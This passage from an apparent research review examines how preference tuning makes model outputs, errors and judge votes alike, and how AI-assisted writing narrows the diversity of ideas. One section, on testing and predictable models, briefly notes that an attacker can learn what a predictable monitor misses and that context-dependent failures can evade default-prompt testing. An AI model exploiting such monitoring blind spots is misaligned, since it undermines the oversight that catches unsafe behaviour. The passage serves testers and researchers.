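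Probability forecasts also have no writing style. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of each of 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure is hard to interpret because forecasters who are unsure about an event all err in the same direction. Two forecasters who independently put every event at about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Spiro lists shared training data, RLHF and similar architecture as possible causes but does not separate their effects.

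Style and errors could still have a common source, such as SFT answers written by the same teacher model. Showing that would require measuring both in the same checkpoints, before and after each stage of training.

### What default prompts can miss

Testers often give a model many prompts and check the outputs for problems. If a tuned model answers ordinary requests in one careful manner, testers may learn little from a thousand such requests about what it does elsewhere. Suppose a model never gives dangerous advice in its usual assistant voice, but does so in 20% of replies written as forum posts. Testers would find no dangerous advice with a thousand default prompts, but would have a 99% chance of finding some with 20 prompts for forum posts. Two models could also look the same in default tests but behave quite differently in a long role-play.

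This is an inference from how tuning changes outputs. None of the studies discussed here tests whether a uniform default manner hides differences of this kind. There is evidence that the chat format affects at least one relevant behaviour, making confident errors. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat template from three tuned models, the number of these errors fell by 47% to 83%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed model weights account for most of the increase over base models, but for Llama 3 8B, removing the template eliminated most of it.

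Asking a model directly for a behaviour can also fail to show whether the model has it. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained had probably kept some behaviour that ordinary instructions no longer brought out.

### The case for predictable models

Narrower behaviour is partly what developers want from tuning. A model that gives safe advice about medicines in fifteen answers out of sixteen is worse than one that gives it every time. The more consistent model is also easier to test, because a tester can learn nearly everything about the other fifteen answers from one. If it gives a wrong answer, it will probably give the same one to everybody, which spreads the harm but also makes the error easier to find and correct.

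Predictable outputs should also make it easier to notice signs that someone has tampered with a model or that an update has changed it. For example, a 5-word shift in sentence length stands out more when the standard deviation is 2 words than when it is 10.

This argument is also an inference, and it depends on the model being predictable in the situations that matter. Consistency under default prompts doesn't guarantee consistency when the model is working as an agent or talking to someone trying to mislead it. And if the predictable model is the monitor, an attacker can learn what it misses. Still, the argument seems right for behaviour where the correct response is clear, such as refusing to help with a poisoning. It is weaker for factual questions the model can't answer, where variation between its answers would be a useful warning.

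### Practical checks

Before relying on disagreement as a warning, a developer can check whether wrong answers get higher disagreement scores on a few hundred questions with known answers. Liu suggests a quicker test that needs no answer key, in which the developer samples ten answers per question and distrusts the method if all ten fall into one group on more than 5% of questions. But the result depends on the grouping method, and a low rate doesn't guarantee that the warnings are reliable.

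For tests of behaviour, it makes sense to spread the same number of outputs over more contexts. A tester with 100 requests could put each one in a text message, a forum post, an official letter and a chat, and sample one answer from each, instead of sampling four answers to the original request. Changing the system prompt and removing the chat template would add more contexts. The tester would need to compare the results context by context, because an average can hide a failure that occurs in only one context.

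Testers with access to the base model and intermediate checkpoints can run the same prompts on all of them. If a problem is common in the base model but absent from the tuned model's default answers, it is worth looking for in the tuned model in unusual contexts. A person could also review factual questions where the tuned model always gives the same answer but the base model's answers vary. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this might catch some confident errors, though they did not test it.

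Measuring how independent judges are requires cases with trusted labels. Measuring accurate judges takes more cases, because a judge that is right 92% of the time makes only about eight mistakes in 100. Even with 400 pairs, Hossain and colleagues' estimate for the three leading models had a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and judged model against known answers, since a judge's bias depends on which model it is judging.

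When comparing two systems, the analyst should also treat each case as one observation, however many judges voted on it. In one set of resampled tests, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they counted every vote separately, but only 52% when they counted cases.

Judges that make different mistakes are worth looking for, as long as they are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. A mixed panel of eleven models had 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models. By majority vote, the three leading models were slightly more accurate on a general test, at 93.3% against 91.5%. On a safety test, where the leading models were right less often, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

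## What similar outputs mean for the diversity of ideas

Similar outputs can matter even when none of them is wrong. Suppose a town asks a thousand residents what to do with its closed bridge, and most of them consult an AI assistant first. People who worry that this will make the proposals alike may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that models offer a narrow range of ideas. Testing it requires comparing a model's proposals with those of people who had no AI. Another claim is that people who use models produce more similar work. Testing that requires an experiment that gives randomly chosen residents access to a model. The broadest claim is that the whole town's debate narrows. Testing that requires real proposals from before and after people adopted AI, and some way to rule out other causes, such as a change in who writes in. Each claim can be true without the next, since residents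 might ignore the model's ideas, or too few might use it to affect the debate. Attributing any of these effects to preference tuning also requires a comparison with a base model.

### Do models offer fewer ideas than people?

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 195 debates from a *New York Times* series in which several invited writers answered the same question. They had models from five companies answer the same questions, then used another model to extract each essay's main argument and judge which arguments substantially overlapped. They found that 65.3% of the human arguments matched no other in the debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar.

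Kim, Chang and colleagues sampled several essays from each model but kept only one representative argument, so the 3.4% measures similarity between models and leaves out any variety within a model's own answers. The human writers were also probably more varied than most groups, because editors who invite people to a debate usually want them to disagree. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays, where no editor chose the writers. Each additional human essay still contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

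When the prompt asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of models' arguments that were unique rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. A typical model's set covered about half of the distinct human arguments, which Kim, Chang and colleagues regard as only a partial recovery. But they don't report how many of those arguments a second group of people would have covered. By their uniqueness figure, only about 35% of human arguments matched one from up to four other writers in the same debate, so a second group might have missed just as many.

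The supporting reasons were harder to diversify. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking for diversity raised the models' share to 22.9%, while giving a model the main argument, biography and tone of different human writers raised it to only about 18%. People more often cited a specific case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models relied on general principles and unnamed research. This part of the study covers only 16 debates.

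Two reward models trained on human preferences scored essays with common arguments higher than essays with unique ones in 66% to 75% of debates. This fits the theory that raters prefer familiar text, but an argument may also be common because it is good. A judge model that scored argument quality also favored common arguments, though slightly less strongly. Since the study included no base models, it can't show whether tuning on such preferences narrowed the range of arguments.

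### Do people who use models write more alike?

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports one of the earliest co-writing experiments, and what seems to be the only one that included a base model. Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers to answer questions such as whether college athletes should be paid. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics: one alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, a tuned model that the paper calls InstructGPT. The order was random. This gave 100 essays per condition, ten on each of ten topics.

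Writers pressed the tab key to see five possible continuations. They had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted suggestions from each model about 70% of the time. The base model contributed 36% of the text in essays written with it, and the tuned model contributed 32%, so heavier use of the tuned model does not explain the results.

Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of those lists overlapped between essays on the same topic. They also grouped similar key points and counted how many distinct ones remained.

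| Measure | No AI | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The percentages for key points depend on how similar two points must be to count as one, but the tuned group scored lowest at all four thresholds tested. On both key-point measures, the tuned group differed significantly from each of the other groups. Overlap did not differ significantly between the base-model group and the people writing alone.

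The increase in similarity came mainly from the text the tuned model supplied. Its five suggestions overlapped more with one another than the base model's did (0.20 versus 0.11). The text people wrote themselves was about as varied with either model.

The effect is small, with overlap about 8% higher in the tuned group than among people writing alone. The main significance test treats the essays as independent, although they share topics and writers. The results also don't establish that a base model has no effect. The base-model group fell between the other two groups on every measure in the table, and an experiment of this size could miss a small difference.

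The two models probably also differed in more than tuning, because OpenAI built the text-davinci-003 series on a newer base model than davinci. No one seems to have since replicated the experiment with a base-model group. The result is therefore an early one about old models, though the experiment's design is still the right one for this question.

Later experiments mostly compare people who have a tuned model with people who have no AI. The best known is *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence adventure stories. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories.

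Access to five ideas raised ratings of stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, by 9.0%. The writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Their average similarity to the other stories in their group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea, and by 0.72 with up to five. Both increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone.

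The two results don't contradict each other. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that novelty is a property of a single work, while diversity is a property of a population. A reader can find a story about a talking compass surprising, but not if forty other people have submitted one. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the collection becomes less varied.

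### Can users restore the variety?

These findings may not apply to ordinary use, where people vary their prompts and edit what they get. Doshi and Hauser's writers could not edit the ideas or change the prompt, and the software sent GPT-4 the same request for every story on a topic. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends their experiment with plots from ten AI personas and suggests that the convergence may come from giving everyone the same setup.

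In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use AI more freely. They had 200 people write short stories and 400 write pitches for a digital camera, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-5 mini as a chat assistant. Most of those with access asked for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and the stories often shared openings such as "I woke up". People then edited the drafts and asked for changes, which restored much of the variety. On most measures, though, their final texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote without the assistant.

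The experiments also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among people with AI, rewarding originality led to more varied pitches. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference was not significant. Much of the gain seems to have come from people's own edits, since extra effort on prompts did not reliably add variety. People with more AI experience relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts, so practice alone may not make texts more varied.

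Another reply is that one answer can present several views, but that can be a loss when the text should express the writer's own opinion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 people who could use GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among the heavy users than among people without access. The heavy users also said their essays were less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them.

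The heavy users' essays contained about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. People who had access to the model but generated little or no text with it wrote much like those without access. These comparisons are not fully randomized, because participants chose how much to use the model. Those who relied on it heavily might have written differently even without it.

A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with the students' own revisions, and asked three models to revise the same drafts. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. This is good evidence that AI editing shifts people's prose toward the dense, impersonal style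 of tuned models, but weaker evidence that the range of ideas narrowed.

### From individual users to a whole culture

The effect on a culture depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express this as

variety = (1 − x)² × D_people + x² × D_AI + 2x(1 − x) × D_mixed

Here x is the share of people who use AI. D_people is the average distance between two texts when neither writer used AI, D_AI is the average when both did, and D_mixed is the average when only one did.

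Suppose D_people and D_mixed are both 0.60 and D_AI is 0.40. If everybody uses AI, variety falls from 0.60 to 0.40, but if half do, it falls only to 0.55. A culture could therefore change little at first and much more later. If AI-assisted texts differ more from other texts, so that D_mixed is 0.65, variety rises slightly to 0.61 when a fifth of people use AI. It rises because AI-assisted texts, although more alike, add a new kind of text to the collection.

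Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from people who used a Qwen model in different ways. They mixed these with texts written without AI to simulate different rates of adoption. Variety fell most steeply when the simulated users copied the model's answers. When people took ideas from the model but wrote the text themselves, full adoption left the hypotheses more varied than those of people working without AI, and the stories slightly less varied. Using five models and many personas instead of one model also preserved more variety in most cases. Participants did not choose whether to adopt AI, so the results for different adoption rates are projections.

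In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) scored the complexity of the writing in nearly 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward, and calculated how much the scores varied each month. After ChatGPT's release, the variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections.

The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but does not establish one. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. In the news articles, much of the drop came right at the launch, when few local reporters could have been using it. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written text, as estimated by a detector, helped predict later variance. The share helped for the abstracts and Reddit but not for the news. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of data for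 each prediction, although ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months when the data ended. With about 40 coefficients estimated from about 60 months of data, the test could easily have fitted noise.

Their rewriting experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. They had three models polish 2,000 Reddit stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. In most cases, the variance in complexity fell, by up to about half, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. One exception was Llama 3, which made the abstracts more varied when asked to correct grammar. Rewriting every text overstates the effect on real writing because many authors don't use AI or use it selectively. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) makes this point about a similar test.

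AI has probably changed scientific writing to some extent. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared more than 37,000 language-technology papers from before and after ChatGPT. Some of the words that became more common were ones GPT-3.5 tended to use when asked to improve older passages. However, neither this study nor that of Sourati and colleagues measures the range of ideas, and a field's vocabulary could change while its researchers pursue as many questions as before.

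A shared tool can also narrow what people do even if it has not been preference-tuned. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the economic evidence, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyze their games. The players improved, but they converged on similar openings.

The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) concludes that human groups also lose diversity through conformity, though more slowly than groups of AI models. In a word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), 86% of guesses were distinct when people played alone, compared with 58% in mixed human-AI groups and 37% in AI-only groups. The human groups' guesses also became less varied over the rounds, though this may be because they were getting closer to the target.

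Mixing people and AI doesn't always reduce variety. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) reports a story-writing experiment in which AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but became less varied, while networks of people and AI ended with the most variety. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the people without AI worked in isolation. A group of people who can read and imitate one another would be a better comparison for predicting how AI affects a culture.

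### Which results can be attributed to preference tuning?

All the main writing studies include some human comparison, but only one includes a base model.

| Study | Human comparison | Base model | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He | Same writers without AI | Yes, but probably not a matched pair | Difference between a tuned and a base model, with some doubt about the cause |
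| Doshi and Hauser | Random group without AI | No | Effect of access to GPT-4's ideas |
| Kim, Chang and colleagues | Earlier essays by invited writers | No | Gap between finished assistants and those writers |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Random group without AI; students' own revisions | No | Effects of AI access and AI editing |
| Jo and Raghavan | Random groups without AI | No | Effects of AI access and of rewards |
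| Nguyen and colleagues | Separate group without AI | No | Differences between ways of using AI |
| Sourati and colleagues | Texts from before ChatGPT | No | Change over time, and effect of AI rewriting |

Even Padmakumar and He's result reflects the effect of tuning as a whole, because text-davinci-003 had been through more than one stage. A new version of their experiment could give writers suggestions from the Olmo 3 base model, its SFT checkpoint, or its DPO checkpoint, while another group writes alone. Their design, in which writers press the tab key to get suggestions, suits this well because a base model can continue an essay without following instructions.

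### Using models to stand in for people

Researchers also use language models in place of human participants, to predict how people would answer a survey or behave in an experiment. This depends on the model's answers varying as people's do. A large study compares base models with their own tuned versions on this task.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' responses. The score is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower score means the model predicted the responses better.

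This score penalizes a model that assigns too much probability to the most common answer. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that assigns those same probabilities scores 0.67. A model that gives A 95% scores 1.23, which is worse, even though both models rank A first.

The tuned versions predicted people worse than their base models did in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Among Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5, while the base models improved from one generation to the next.

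Tuning seems to have shifted the models' choices as well as concentrating them. If it had only made the models more confident in the same answers, their top choices would have matched people's at least as often as before, but they matched less often. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT or other training stages.

Describing individual participants to the models, with details such as age, nationality and education, changed the predictions by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. A researcher who gives a tuned model 200 different biographies may therefore get much the same answers each time. Personas might still improve the overall mixture of answers, but this test did not measure that mixture.

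Further training can also make a model more like people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection, predicted behaviour on new tasks better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. For simulating varied people, a base model or one trained on human answers is therefore a more promising starting point than a standard assistant. Either would still need checking against a sample of real people from the population being studied, particularly for opinions, because many Psych-201 tasks are laboratory exercises such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word.
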